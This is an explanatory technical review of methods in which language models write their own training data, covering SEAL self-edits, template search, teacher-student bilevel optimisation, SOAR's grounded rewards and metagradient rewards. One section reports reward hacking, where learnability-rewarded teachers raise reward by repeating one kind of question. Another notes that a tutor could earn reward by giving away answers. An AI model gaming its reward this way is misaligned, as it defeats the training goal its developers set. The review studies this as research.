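Zweiger and colleagues also tested whether the model could keep what it learned. They updated one model on a sequence of passages, and after each update they retested it on the questions for all the earlier ones. Its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell but didn't collapse completely. The reward depends only on the current passage, so the outer loop doesn't favour self-edits that preserve older knowledge. They propose penalising self-edits that damage earlier performance, one of several possible remedies for forgetting.

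### Letting the model choose the format

In SEAL, a person chooses a template that tells the model to write implications, rewrites or questions, and the model only fills it in. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let the model write the template too.

Simply removing the instructions doesn't work. Cheong and colleagues found a published SEAL result in which the model received the passage with no instruction and its accuracy was 13.8%. They instead explained the goal to the model and asked it for a template with an instruction for turning passages into training text and a set of fine-tuning settings.

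In each round, Qwen3-8B wrote five templates and filled in each one three times for each of 50 passages. In one variant, the model had no record of earlier templates. In the other, its prompt included an archive of the two best and two worst templates so far, with their scores. The table shows accuracy on 200 other passages.

| Template | Before the outer loop | Best result | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
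| Human-written, implications | 20.3% | 27.9% | 27.4% |
| Human-written, rewrites | 50.3% | 50.3% | 40.7% |
| Model-written, no archive | 26.3% | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| Model-written, with archive | 4.4% | 45.1% | 36.5% |

The 4.4% resulted from a learning rate so high that fine-tuning badly damaged the model. Each test used a single template for all 200 passages, and the first template had this setting. Two training templates had the same problem and went into the archive as examples of failure. The model then produced more sensible settings.

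The archive variant then came fairly close to the best human template, but Cheong and colleagues had started the archive with SEAL's two best templates (rewrites and the long list of implications). The model mostly combined them, asking for paraphrases in several formats followed by a list of implications. Without the archive, it ended up asking for metaphors, if-then statements and paradoxes, which apparently preserved few of the facts needed to answer the questions.

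In both variants the model soon stopped exploring. Cheong and colleagues measured how much the wording of the five templates in each round overlapped. The score rose from 0.79 to about 0.92 without the archive, and from 0.81 to 0.98 with it. They attribute this to the outer loop's filtered fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate a few winning templates, and suggest rewarding new templates for being different.

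The archive made the problem worse because its two best entries never changed. No new template beat their recorded scores of about 49%. Those scores came from SEAL's own experiments, in which the training text included the original passage. Cheong and colleagues left the passage out to measure the effect of the model's text alone, so the new templates were probably being compared with scores from an easier test.

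The results for the human-written rewrite template are the most worrying for SEAL. Two rounds of the outer loop raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 55.6% in Zweiger and colleagues' experiment, but four rounds lowered it from 50.3% to 40.7% in Cheong and colleagues' experiment. Cheong and colleagues noticed that the rewrites became shorter as accuracy fell. They suspect that longer rewrites give the model more chances to get a fact wrong, so selection favours short ones that leave facts out.

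Cheong and colleagues didn't replicate the experiment exactly, though. Besides leaving out the passage, they used a different model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, settings tuned for the older model, two winners per passage instead of one, and a different grader. Any of these could have contributed to the decline. Including the original passage may be important for stability, because it gives the model something accurate to learn from even if its own text is poor.

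### The proposal to split the roles

Both groups used a single model to write the text and to learn from it. Zweiger and colleagues briefly note that these roles could be split between two models. A teacher could write the self-edits, a student could train on them, and reinforcement learning could train the teacher to maximise the student's improvement. They cite Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's work on distillation for the teacher-student arrangement, but in that work the teacher's training didn't depend on how well the student did.

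The researchers also imagine a model that specialises in writing training data for future models, which could help once developers have used up the public supply of human text. They want to try having several language models train each other, according to *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*, an article from their department, MIT EECS.

Zweiger and colleagues didn't test a separate teacher that was rewarded for the learner's results. In their experiments, GPT-4.1 wrote training data for another model but received no reward based on that model's results. SEAL used a single model to write the data and learn from it, and rewarded that model for the results.

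Each outer update in SEAL changes the one model that both writes the lists and learns from them, so higher accuracy could mean that the lists are better, that the model has become better at learning from lists, or both. If a separate teacher wrote the lists and every student started from the same fixed weights, a lasting improvement would have to come from the teacher's lists.

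## How the optimisation problem changes when the roles are split

In SEAL, each outer update changes the learner as well as the teacher, because the two share weights. If the teacher has its own weights, training it no longer changes the learner, which simplifies the mathematics but creates some new problems.

### The two terms of the gradient

Let $S(\theta)$ be the score that a model with weights $\theta$ gets on a real test, and let $x$ be a lesson, such as one of SEAL's self-edits. Training on the lesson changes the weights to $\theta'$, and the reward is the improvement:

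$$r(x,\theta) = S(\theta') - S(\theta), \qquad \theta' = \text{Train}(\theta, x)$$

SEAL's basic reward is a rougher version that only records whether this number is above zero. The average reward is $J(\theta) = \sum_x p_\theta(x)\, r(x,\theta)$. Since $\theta$ appears in both factors, the product rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big( r(x,\theta)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) \big) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big( \nabla_\theta\, r(x,\theta) \big)$$

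The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which makes lessons with a high reward more probable. The second changes the learner so that the same lessons earn a higher reward. Zweiger and colleagues use a stop-gradient to drop the second term and keep the first. The mark on a single answer gives no gradient, but the average mark over many lessons and tests can change smoothly with the weights, so the second term exists even if it is hard to compute.

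Substituting the definition of the reward splits the second term again:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big( \nabla_\theta\, r(x,\theta) \big) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big( \nabla_\theta\, S(\theta') \big) - \nabla_\theta\, S(\theta)$$

The first part is useful because it moves the model towards weights from which training ends well. MAML, a 2017 method that Sundaram and colleagues cite as a precedent for SOAR, trains models to learn quickly in this way. The second part has a minus sign, so it moves the model towards weights that score badly before the lesson. Rewarding improvement can therefore reward a low starting point, because a model that starts lower has more room to improve.

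The stop-gradient removes this incentive together with the useful part. Rewarding the final score $S(\theta')$ instead of the improvement also removes the incentive. This leaves the first term unchanged on average, because the starting score is the same for every lesson and only acts as a baseline.

### A toy case with two lessons

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A shared model writes lesson A with probability $p$ and otherwise writes lesson B. Practice in writing A already teaches the model part of what A contains, so studying A yields a gain of only $1-p$. Studying B always yields 0.2. The mean gain is:

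$$J(p) = p(1-p) + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.8p - p^2$$

The full gradient is the slope of this curve, $0.8 - 2p$. It reaches zero at $p = 0.4$, where the mean gain is 0.36.

The stop-gradient version treats the gain from A as a constant, so its slope is the gain from A minus the gain from B, or $(1-p) - 0.2 = 0.8 - p$. Training now converges to $p = 0.8$, where both lessons yield 0.2 and the mean gain is therefore also 0.2. The stop-gradient drops the term $-p$, which is the effect of extra practice on the value of lesson A.

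The full gradient produces the larger gain, 0.36 against 0.20, but it can do so by leaving the model with more to learn. If practice in writing A raises the model's starting score by $p$, the same amount by which it reduces the gain, then the model at $p = 0.4$ starts at 0.40 and ends at 0.76 on average, while the model at $p = 0.8$ starts at 0.80 and ends at 1.00.

Now suppose a separate teacher writes the lessons for a fixed student, which gains 0.7 from A and 0.2 from B whatever the teacher does. These are the shared model's gains at $p = 0.3$, as if the student were a copy made at that point. The mean gain is $0.7p + 0.2(1-p)$, which has a constant slope of 0.5, so the teacher ends up always writing A.

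| Arrangement | Slope | Resting point | Mean gain | Learner's starting score | Mean score after the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model, full gradient | $0.8 - 2p$ | $p = 0.4$ | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Shared model, stop-gradient | $0.8 - p$ | $p = 0.8$ | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Separate teacher, fixed student | $0.5$ | $p = 1$ | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

A stop-gradient therefore doesn't fully reproduce a separate teacher, because each update still changes the learner even though the gradient leaves out that effect. In the toy case, the gain from A shrinks as the shared model writes A more often, whereas the fixed student's gain stays at 0.7.

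The separate student has by far the largest gain, but it ends at the same score as the shared model with the stop-gradient. It gains more because it has had less practice and so starts from a lower score. Comparing the two designs by improvement alone would suggest that splitting the roles helped a lot, when in this case it made no difference to the final score.

### The bilevel problem

With weights $\phi$ for the teacher, $\theta$ for the student and $X$ for a set of lessons, the problem becomes:

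$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{X\sim p_\phi}\big( S(\theta'(X)) - S(\theta) \big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta'(X) = \text{Train}(\theta, X)$$

This is a bilevel problem, because the teacher's objective depends on the result of the student's training. Sundaram and colleagues write SOAR's objective in essentially this form, and SEAL's is the special case in which $\phi$ and $\theta$ are the same weights. The teacher's weights affect the reward only through the choice of $X$, so the gradient has a single term:

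$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim p_\phi}\big( (S(\theta'(X)) - S(\theta))\, \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(X) \big)$$

The second term is exactly zero for the teacher, so the policy gradient is correct without a stop-gradient. The starting score is now a constant that the teacher can't lower.

*From Data to Rewards* (Benechehab, Singer and colleagues, 2025) traces bilevel optimisation to von Stackelberg, who in 1934 modelled an economic leader whose best decision depends on how a follower will respond. In teacher-student training, the teacher is the leader and the student's training is the follower's response. In the strict version of the problem, the follower finds its best response, but SOAR's student takes only ten training steps from its initial weights.

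Benechehab and colleagues describe two standard ways to compute the leader's gradient. The first, unrolling, differentiates through every step of the follower's training. The second, implicit differentiation, uses the conditions that hold at the follower's optimum and solves a linear system to approximate the gradient. Sundaram and colleagues consider unrolling impractical when the inner training has many steps. Their policy gradient avoids unrolling because it needs only the student's score, not a derivative of the student's training.

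### Earlier bilevel methods

The first systems to optimise training data in this way mostly dealt with images. A pixel can change by a tiny amount, so a gradient can pass from the student's final score back to the training image. Language-model teachers use reinforcement learning partly because words can't be adjusted in such small steps.

Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2018), in *Dataset Distillation*, had no teacher network at all and optimised the pixels directly. With real images $X$, synthetic images $\tilde{X}$, a loss $\ell$ and a learning rate $\eta$, their basic problem was:

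$$\min_{\tilde{X},\,\eta}\; \ell\big(X,\; \theta_0 - \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_0} \ell(\tilde{X}, \theta_0)\big)$$

The outer loss measures the student's error on real images after one training step on the synthetic ones. The researchers then extended the method to several steps. A network trained on ten synthetic images, one for each digit, reached 94% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 99% for a network trained on the full set of 60,000 images.

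The 94% accuracy depended on starting from one particular set of random weights. The images often looked like noise, and Wang and colleagues found that they worked poorly from other starting weights because they encoded information about the network as well as the digits. When the researchers optimised the images over many random starts, 100 images gave 80% accuracy. For a simple linear model, they found that the synthetic set needs at least as many examples as the input has dimensions for one training step to work from any starting weights.

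Such, Rawal and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Teaching Networks*, trained a network to generate the training images. To stop it from tailoring the images to one student, they began each update to the generator with a new student, which had new random weights and an architecture chosen from a set. Students learned about nine times faster from the generated data than from real data, and the data also worked for architectures that had not been used to train the generator. But differentiating through the student's training was unstable. Even with an earlier remedy, optimisation diverged whenever the researchers increased the student's number of training steps, until they normalised the weights of both networks.

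*Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) is closer to the use of a teacher in language-model training. A teacher labels unlabelled images, a student trains on those labels, and the method updates the teacher according to the student's performance on images with known labels. *Semi-Supervised Learning via Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference for Wireless Systems* (2024) gives the teacher's objective as the sum of the teacher's and the student's errors on the labelled data. Training the student to completion before every teacher update would be slow, so the method alternates one student step with one teacher step. Each update then takes little compute, but the student keeps changing between teacher updates.

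Two years later, *Self Meta Pseudo Labels* (2022) went back to using one set of weights as both teacher and student, as SEAL does, but did so because storing two networks took up too much graphics memory. The network labels a batch of images, trains on the labels it is most confident about, and then makes a second update based on how the first affected its performance on labelled examples.

### What splitting the roles makes easier

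With a fixed student, a lesson has the same expected reward throughout the teacher's training, though individual measurements vary because the student's training involves chance. Partly for this reason, Sundaram and colleagues return SOAR's student to its earlier weights after each inner run, so that every set of questions is tried on the same student.

Old scores also remain valid, so a developer could store every scored lesson and train later versions of the teacher on all of them.

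Reusing lessons in a policy gradient requires a correction, though, because the new teacher might write them more or less often than the old one did. The standard correction multiplies each reward by $p_{\phi_{\text{new}}}(x) / p_{\phi_{\text{old}}}(x)$, which can become extreme for long texts. If the new teacher gives each token a probability 1% higher, the ratio for a 1,000-token lesson is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. Filtered fine-tuning on the best stored lessons avoids this ratio, but it keeps the teacher closer to what its earlier versions wrote.

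A third advantage is that learning to write doesn't interfere with learning to answer, because the teacher and student have separate weights. In a shared model, training on either task can undo some of what the model learned from the other.

### What it costs

Most obviously, splitting the roles requires storing and training a second model. SOAR's inner loops also take a lot of compute. For each teacher update, Sundaram and colleagues train a student four times on each of four sets of questions, for a total of 16 training runs, or 3,200 over the maximum of 200 updates. A full experiment took 48 to 60 hours on 32 high-end chips, even though the models were small. However, much of this compute goes into measuring rewards, so a single model with the same kind of reward would also need much of it.

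A teacher may also fit its lessons to one student, as happened with the distilled images. SOAR doesn't show whether this happens with text. Its questions helped fresh students, but those students all started from the same base model as the student that supplied the teacher's rewards. Varying the student, as Such and colleagues did with their image classifiers, would make the teacher more general but would also add another source of variation to the reward.

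A fixed student, which always returns to its starting point, can't build on what it has learned. The developer eventually has to replace it with an improved version, as SOAR does when the teacher's recent rewards are high enough. The old scores go out of date at each replacement, whereas in SEAL they do so at every update.

In the toy case, a student that has learned everything in lesson A gains nothing from studying it again. The teacher's slope changes from 0.5 to −0.2, so the teacher should switch to B. But a teacher that writes A 99% of the time gets little evidence that B is now better. Something similar seems to happen in SOAR. In one run on HARP, a collection of competition mathematics problems, the teacher's reward rose from step 18 to step 27 and triggered a replacement. The reward then fell and fluctuated, and it did not rise steadily again until steps 80 to 86.

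The last drawback of splitting the roles is that the student may not learn the teacher's skill at writing training data. SOAR, for example, trains only the teacher to write questions. In SEAL, one model fills both roles, so after the outer loop it can turn a new document into training text itself. With split roles, a developer who wanted the student to keep learning from new documents would have to keep the teacher as well.

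### One reward for a whole training run

Splitting the roles doesn't solve the problem of credit assignment, which is to work out which of the teacher's examples deserve the reward. The student usually trains on many examples before anyone tests it. If the teacher writes $n$ examples independently, the log-probability of the set is the sum of their log-probabilities, and the update from one set $X$ is:

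$$R(X) \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(x_i)$$

Every example has the same multiplier $R(X)$, the reward for the whole set. In SOAR, each set has $n = 64$ questions. If three excellent questions caused all of the student's improvement and a fourth was harmful, the update would still make all 64 more probable, using the same multiplier for each.

Over many sets, good questions should still earn a higher average reward because they will appear more often in sets that do well, but each set's reward is a noisy measure of any one question. As a rough illustration, suppose each question adds an independent amount to the reward, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The other 63 questions then contribute noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{63}$, or about $7.9\sigma$. Averaging that noise down to $\sigma$, the size of a single question's effect, would take about 63 sets, each with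 its own training runs.

SOAR trains four students on each set, which reduces a different kind of noise, the chance variation in the student's training. This gives a better estimate of the set's value but doesn't show which of its questions helped. The rewards are also very small. Each student takes a test of 64 hard problems, so one extra correct answer raises its score by 1.6 percentage points, and an average gain of just over one point is enough for SOAR to replace the student.

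Smaller sets would make it clearer which questions helped the student, but they would also change the student less, so its improvement would be harder to measure. Sundaram and colleagues compared sets of 32 and 64 questions and found a modest advantage for 64. They ran only two teachers per combination of settings, so the result is weak evidence about the best size.

Thrush, Park and colleagues estimate in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) that using one reward per dataset could in principle require thousands of times more computation than ordinary reinforcement learning for language models. In one of their experiments, the generator wrote 98,304 paraphrases of Wikipedia articles for every update, and a single reward would reduce the effect of all that text to one number.

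Thrush and colleagues also tested how much it matters whether each generated text gets its own reward. Their generator received English articles to paraphrase, and its reward depended on how well a second model, trained on the paraphrases, predicted text in German, Spanish, French or Italian. The prompt never mentioned another language. When each paraphrase had its own reward, computed from metagradients, the generator learned to write in the right language within 120 updates. When the paraphrases all shared the second model's result as their reward, the generator failed, except in rare cases where it ended up repeating a few words.

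More updates might have helped the shared reward, but they would have taken a lot of compute. SOAR's teacher did learn from shared rewards, and one likely reason is that the base model already wrote some useful questions, so training only had to make them more common. In contrast, a model asked to paraphrase an English article will hardly ever answer in German by chance.

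## Rewarding a separate teacher for its student's measured progress

A grounded reward scores a teacher by how much its student improves on real problems. The idea predates its use with language models. In *Reinforcement Teaching*, Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train a teacher to improve how a student learns, with the student's learning progress shaping the teacher's reward. In SOAR, Sundaram and colleagues applied the idea to a language model that writes mathematics questions for a copy of itself. They wanted to know whether a model that had stopped making progress on a set of hard problems could write easier questions that would help it improve.

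### Finding problems the model fails

*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under most existing reinforcement learning methods, a model learns nothing from a question it always fails or always solves. To study questions that a model always fails, Sundaram and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model with 3 billion weights, attempt problems from three collections of competition mathematics 128 times each. They kept only the problems it never solved, which were 719 of 5,000 from MATH, 1,428 of 4,768 from HARP and 316 of 674 from OlympiadBench. They used half of each group for training and the other half for testing.

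Failing 128 times doesn't prove that a problem is impossible for the model. If the model solves a problem once in 400 attempts on average, it has a 73% chance of failing all 128 attempts and an 8% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 new ones. Sundaram and colleagues' main measure is pass@32, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 32 attempts. Before any training, the model's pass@32 on the hard MATH test problems was 7.5%, so it could already solve some of them, though rarely.

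### One round of training

The teacher and student both start as copies of the Llama model. A round of the outer loop then goes as follows:

1. The teacher writes 256 questions with answers, in response to a fixed prompt that suggests some topics and sets the format. The training program splits them into four sets of 64.
2. For each set, the program trains four copies of the current student for ten steps, marking their solutions against the teacher's answers.
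3. Each trained copy takes a test of 64 hard problems from the training set, and so does the student as it was before the round.
4. The reward for a set is the average improvement of its four students.
5. The program updates the teacher and returns the student to its earlier weights.

The teacher never sees the hard problems and gets information about them only through the reward. Nobody checks whether its questions make sense or its answers are right. Sundaram and colleagues left sample questions out of the prompt because the teacher often copied them in early experiments.

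Both loops use RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each reward with the average of the others in its group. Suppose the four sets change their students' scores by 2, 1, 0 and −1 percentage points. The first set's reward is 2 and the other three average 0, so its weight in the update is 2. The remaining weights are about 0.67, −0.67 and −2.

The weights always add up to zero, which solves a small technical problem. The program throws away outputs in the wrong format and asks the teacher for replacements. If $S$ is the set of acceptable outputs, an accepted output $y$ has log-probability

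$$\log p_\phi(y) - \log p_\phi(S)$$

The second term depends on the teacher's weights $\phi$, but it is the same for every output, so it cancels from the gradient when the program multiplies it by weights that add up to zero across the outputs. The update can therefore ignore the filter. This wouldn't work for plain REINFORCE, where those weights need not add up to zero.

### Promoting the student

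SOAR promotes a trained student to be the starting point for later rounds when the average reward over the last three rounds exceeds one percentage point. It takes the set with the highest reward in the current round and picks the student with the median score from that set's four students. Picking the median makes it less likely that a student gets promoted because of a lucky run.

Sundaram and colleagues also trained teachers without promotion, and these teachers' questions were less useful. In each run, the sets that led to promotions contain a total of between 128 and 256 questions, which the researchers call promotion questions.

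### Results against direct training

Sundaram and colleagues ran SOAR on MATH and HARP and held out OlympiadBench to test whether the questions helped on another dataset. They evaluated the promoted student without further training, and also trained new students on the promotion questions together with the hard training problems. The table gives pass@32 on the hard test problems. In the OlympiadBench column, the first figure comes from SOAR runs on MATH and the second from runs on HARP.

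| Training | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| Hard problems only | 9.6% | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| Hard problems only, four times the samples | 12.4% | | |
| SOAR, promoted student | 18.1% | 11.8% | 9.9%, 11.7% |
| Hard problems and promotion questions | 18.9% | 12.3% | 10.6%, 12.0% |
| Hard problems and 128 real MATH questions | 21.8% | 11.9% | 14.6% |
| Hard problems and 6,750 real MATH questions | 22.0% | 16.2% | 13.1% |

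Compared with training on the hard problems alone, adding the promotion questions raised pass@32 by 9.3 points on MATH and, by Sundaram and colleagues' count, 4.2 on HARP. These gains are about 75% and 50%, respectively, of those from adding the full set of human-written MATH questions. On HARP, the promotion questions did about as well as 128 real MATH questions and better than 128 real HARP questions, which gave only 8.7%. Most individual attempts still failed, with the success rate on MATH rising from 0.5% to 1.7%.

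The promoted student never trained on the hard problems, which only determined which questions the teacher learned to write and which student got promoted. Even so, a few dozen training steps on questions from a copy of the same model raised the student's pass@32 on MATH from 7.5% to 18.1%. Students that trained first on the promotion questions and then on the hard MATH problems kept improving after the switch, which suggests that the easier questions had made the hard ones learnable.

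The questions also helped on OlympiadBench, which was not used in the teacher's reward. In their text, Sundaram and colleagues report gains of 6 points for questions from the MATH runs and 3 for those from the HARP runs. In their full results, the gains are 3.7 and 5.1, so it is unclear which questions helped more.

The researchers trained four teachers on each of MATH and HARP, but the figures for promotion questions come from runs that had several promotions, usually two question sets per figure. Choosing successful runs could have inflated these figures. However, all four final teachers also wrote 128 new questions each, and students trained on those reached 19.1% on MATH and 11.2% on HARP, so the choice of runs explains little or none of the gain on MATH.

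It's unclear whether direct training would have done as well with the same amount of computation. Quadrupling the number of attempts per problem gave a gain of 2.8 points, and training for longer didn't help, because test performance fell in the later stages. But training a new student took about 12 hours on eight chips, and a SOAR run used 16 to 20 times as many chip-hours, far more than quadrupling the attempts would account for. The comparison shows that direct training doesn't easily catch up, but not that SOAR is the best use of the chips.

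It is also unclear how much of the gain depended on training the teacher. On MATH, training the student on questions from the untrained base model also beat direct training, though less reliably than using the trained teacher's questions. Almost any supply of solvable questions seems to help a model that is getting no reward.

### The learnability reward

Most systems in which a language model writes its own questions score them with a proxy reward, rather than by training a student on them and measuring its improvement. A common proxy is the learnability reward, which favours questions of moderate difficulty for the student, because the student learns nothing from questions it always solves or always fails.

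Absolute Zero and R-Zero, both from 2025, are data-free self-play systems, in which models generate questions and learn from them without any human-written problems. Absolute Zero uses coding tasks, so it can check an answer by running a program. Being data-free is an advantage over SOAR, which needs a few hundred hard problems with known answers to compute its reward.

Sundaram and colleagues trained three teachers with a learnability reward for comparison. The student attempted each question 32 times, and its success rate $s$ determined the reward:

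$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On their project page, Sundaram and colleagues describe this reward as favouring questions that the student solves about half the time. The formula doesn't do that. A question that the student solves in half of its attempts earns 0.5, while one that it solves once in 32 attempts earns 0.97. Very hard questions carry a risk, because the student may fail all 32 attempts and the teacher then gets nothing. For a question with a true success rate of $p$, the expected reward is

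$$(1-p) - (1-p)^{32}$$

This reward is highest, at 0.87, when the student's success rate is about 11%, so the teachers used for comparison had an incentive to write hard questions rather than moderately difficult ones. Other versions peak at a success rate of one half, including the reward described in *TTSR* (2026), which is based on the variance of the student's results.

### Grounded and learnability teachers compared

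Sundaram and colleagues compared the two rewards by having each trained teacher write 128 questions and then training new students on those questions together with the hard problems. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of pass@32 across students, and a measure of how varied the questions were.

| Teacher's reward | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress on hard MATH problems | 19.1 ± 3.7 | | 9.0 ± 4.0 | 32.0 |
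| Progress on hard HARP problems | | 11.2 ± 1.7 | 11.1 ± 2.9 | 34.7 |
| Learnability | 14.1 ± 7.5 | 9.6 ± 2.1 | 9.1 ± 5.2 | 10.8 |

The learnability teachers did worse on average than the grounded teachers on MATH and HARP, and their results varied a lot. Some wrote very effective questions, but students of one of the three made little or no progress on any of the three collections, whereas students of the different grounded teachers improved at similar rates. On OlympiadBench, the learnability teachers did about as well as the grounded teachers from the MATH runs.

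The diversity measure is the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set of questions contains. It would be 1 if all 128 questions were the same and 128 if they had nothing in common. The base model scored 34.9 before any training, so the grounded teachers kept nearly all of its variety and the learnability teachers lost about 70% of it. A teacher with a learnability reward can earn a high reward by repeating one kind of question of the right difficulty. Repetition is less likely to earn a high grounded reward, because 64 versions of one question will probably not help a student with 64 different hard problems.

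Sundaram and colleagues see this as reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. This fits earlier findings they cite from Shafayat and colleagues (2025) and Chae and colleagues (2025) of cases where performance suddenly collapsed after long training on self-generated rewards.

One teacher's failure is weak evidence by itself. There were eight grounded teachers and three learnability teachers, so if one of the 11 was going to fail regardless of its reward, there was a 27% chance that it would be a learnability teacher. The difference in diversity is much larger and is better evidence that the two rewards lead to different behaviour.

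The experiment also put the learnability reward at some disadvantage. The reward can score each question separately, but Sundaram and colleagues averaged it over each set for consistency with SOAR, which hid the differences between questions. They also used the training settings they had chosen for SOAR. Their version had nothing to discourage repetition, unlike newer systems. *TTCS* (2026) penalises questions that copy the reference questions or resemble others in the same batch, and *TTSR* adds a diversity term to its reward.

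So the comparison shows that a simple learnability reward can fail where a grounded one works, but not that every proxy must fail. In the preprint's abstract, Sundaram and colleagues claim that grounded rewards outperform "intrinsic reward schemes" from earlier self-play. In the abstract of the ICML 2026 version, they claim only that grounded rewards outperform learnability rewards.

### Useful questions with wrong answers

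Sundaram and colleagues used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge the promotion questions. It rated 63% as well posed, meaning that they made mathematical sense and had a definite answer, but only 32.8% as having a fully correct answer.

The teacher's questions in one HARP run varied in type and quality. An early one asks for the area of a one-metre path around a garden of 15 by 8 metres, and the teacher correctly answers 50. Another asks for the roots of $x^3 - 6x^2 + 11x - 6$, which the teacher correctly gives as 1, 2 and 3. A third asks for the value of $x$ in $f(x) = (x^2+1)/(x-1)$ without saying what $f(x)$ equals, and the teacher gives the answer as 2. As the student improved, the questions changed from word problems to short equations in algebra and calculus.

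The researchers conclude that a question's structure and content matter more than a correct answer. They point out that the learnability teachers' questions helped less, even though 55% of those teachers' answers were correct. But the researchers attribute the worse results to those questions being far less varied, so the comparison can't separate the effect of correctness from that of diversity.

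SOAR's scoring suggests a simpler explanation, that many of the teacher's wrong answers do no harm. The student gets 120 points for matching the teacher's answer, 10 or 20 for a different answer in the required format, and 0 for no answer in that format. If the teacher's answer is wrong and none of the student's 32 attempts match it, almost all of them get the same low score. The weights in the update are then close to zero, so the student learns little from the question except perhaps to use the right format.

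On this explanation, most of the benefit could come from the third of the questions that have correct answers. A set of 128 would contain 42 of these, and a set of 256 would contain 84. That may be enough, since 128 real questions worked nearly as well on MATH as 6,750. Wrong answers would do more damage if the student made the same mistakes as the teacher, because training would then reinforce those mistakes. Such overlap is plausible because the student and teacher are copies of one model. Removing the questions with wrong answers and training new students on the rest would help show which explanation is right.

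Filtering the teacher's questions to keep only those with correct answers would discard two thirds of a set that is known to work. On teaching ability, the finding suggests only that a teacher can help without being able to answer all of its own questions, at least when the student writes its own solutions. A student that copied the teacher's answers would learn its mistakes.

### Does a good teacher have to be a good solver?

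SOAR's training didn't make the teacher any better at solving the hard MATH test problems. Sundaram and colleagues take this as evidence that teaching and solving are largely separate abilities. The result does show that training can improve a model's questions without improving its solutions. This isn't very surprising, because the teacher was never rewarded for solving problems itself, but if the two abilities shared a skill, training could have improved both somewhat.

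All of SOAR's teachers started from the same model, so none was a much better or worse solver than the others. The results therefore don't show that solving ability is irrelevant to teaching. A model that couldn't do algebra at all would presumably write poor algebra questions. Researchers would have to train teachers from models of different strengths, and give them the same student, to find out how much solving ability a teacher needs.

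There is also some evidence that better solvers aren't necessarily better teachers. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) argues that developers often reward a future teacher for the wrong skill, solving hard problems from scratch, when its job will be to write explanations that a student can learn from.

*How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) reports an experiment on a different teaching task, continuing a student's partial solution. The original teacher solved 57.8% of problems from scratch but only 53.7% when it had to continue from a student's work. Ordinary reinforcement learning on whole problems raised the second figure by half a point. Training on students' partial solutions instead produced a teacher that was better at continuing them but less accurate on whole problems. This is evidence that practice in solving problems doesn't automatically prepare a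 teacher to help with someone else's attempt. But continuing a partial solution is still a form of solving, so solving and teaching are more similar here than in SOAR.

*RSIMed* (2026) compares medical tasks that a system generated for itself with tasks from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The untrained student answered each task eight times. It gave a mixture of right and wrong answers, which GRPO and similar methods need, more often on its own system's tasks. This shows that those tasks offered more opportunity to learn, but not that the student learned more from them. The result may also reflect how well the tasks matched the student more than any general teaching skill.

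These results support the more modest claim that a model's skill at solving problems is a poor guide to how much its questions or guidance will help a particular student, and that training can improve one without the other.

### Larger models and other subjects

The published SOAR results all come from one model with 3 billion weights, working on mathematics. In her talk slides, *Self-improving at the Frontier of Learnability*, Sundaram mentions new results that show the same trends in models with 8 billion weights, but gives no figures. She lists subjects outside mathematics and programming as an open question. These would be harder for SOAR because its reward requires real problems that a program can mark.

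*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) used a related reward to train larger models, with 4 to 27 billion weights, as tutors. The reward was the learning gain of a fixed language model acting as the student. The largest tutor had the highest win rate against human teachers of any tutor compared on MathDial, a test of mathematics tutoring. These tutors hold conversations instead of writing training questions, so the result doesn't replicate SOAR, but it suggests that rewards based on a student's progress can work with a model nine times the size of SOAR's.

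The tutoring experiments also found that such a reward isn't enough on its own. Whether it favours teaching or giving answers depends on how the researchers measure learning. If the student's test repeats the problem from the lesson, a tutor could earn a high reward by giving away the answer. SOAR's teacher can't do this because it never sees the hard problems. *The Assistance Dilemma* proposes training a tutor with a varied group of students so that it doesn't adapt to one student's weaknesses.

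Sundaram and colleagues say SOAR's main limitation is the amount of computation it needs, and they suggest looking for substitutes for the reward that need less.

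## Cheaper rewards for a separate teacher

A full SOAR run trains up to 3,200 students to produce rewards for one teacher, because it measures students' improvement on real problems. Three other methods need far less student training, or none. One calculates how much each text contributed to a training run, another how probable an explanation makes a known solution, and the third how much the student and a stronger model disagree. Each method has its own weaknesses, and a teacher may find ways to raise the reward without helping the student.

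### Metagradients

Dataset Policy Gradient, the method that Thrush and colleagues used to give each generated text its own reward, still trains a student for every update to the generator. The saving is that one training run produces thousands of rewards. The training program gives each text $x_i$ a weight $w_i$ in the student's loss:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, \ell(\theta, x_i)$$

Every weight is 1, so the weights have no effect on the training itself. Once the student has its new weights $\theta'$, the program computes its score $S(\theta')$ and differentiates that score, back through the whole training run, with respect to each $w_i$:

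$$r_i = \frac{\partial S(\theta')}{\partial w_i}\bigg|_{w=1}$$

This metagradient is the reward for text $x_i$. It estimates how much the student's score would rise if that text counted slightly more.

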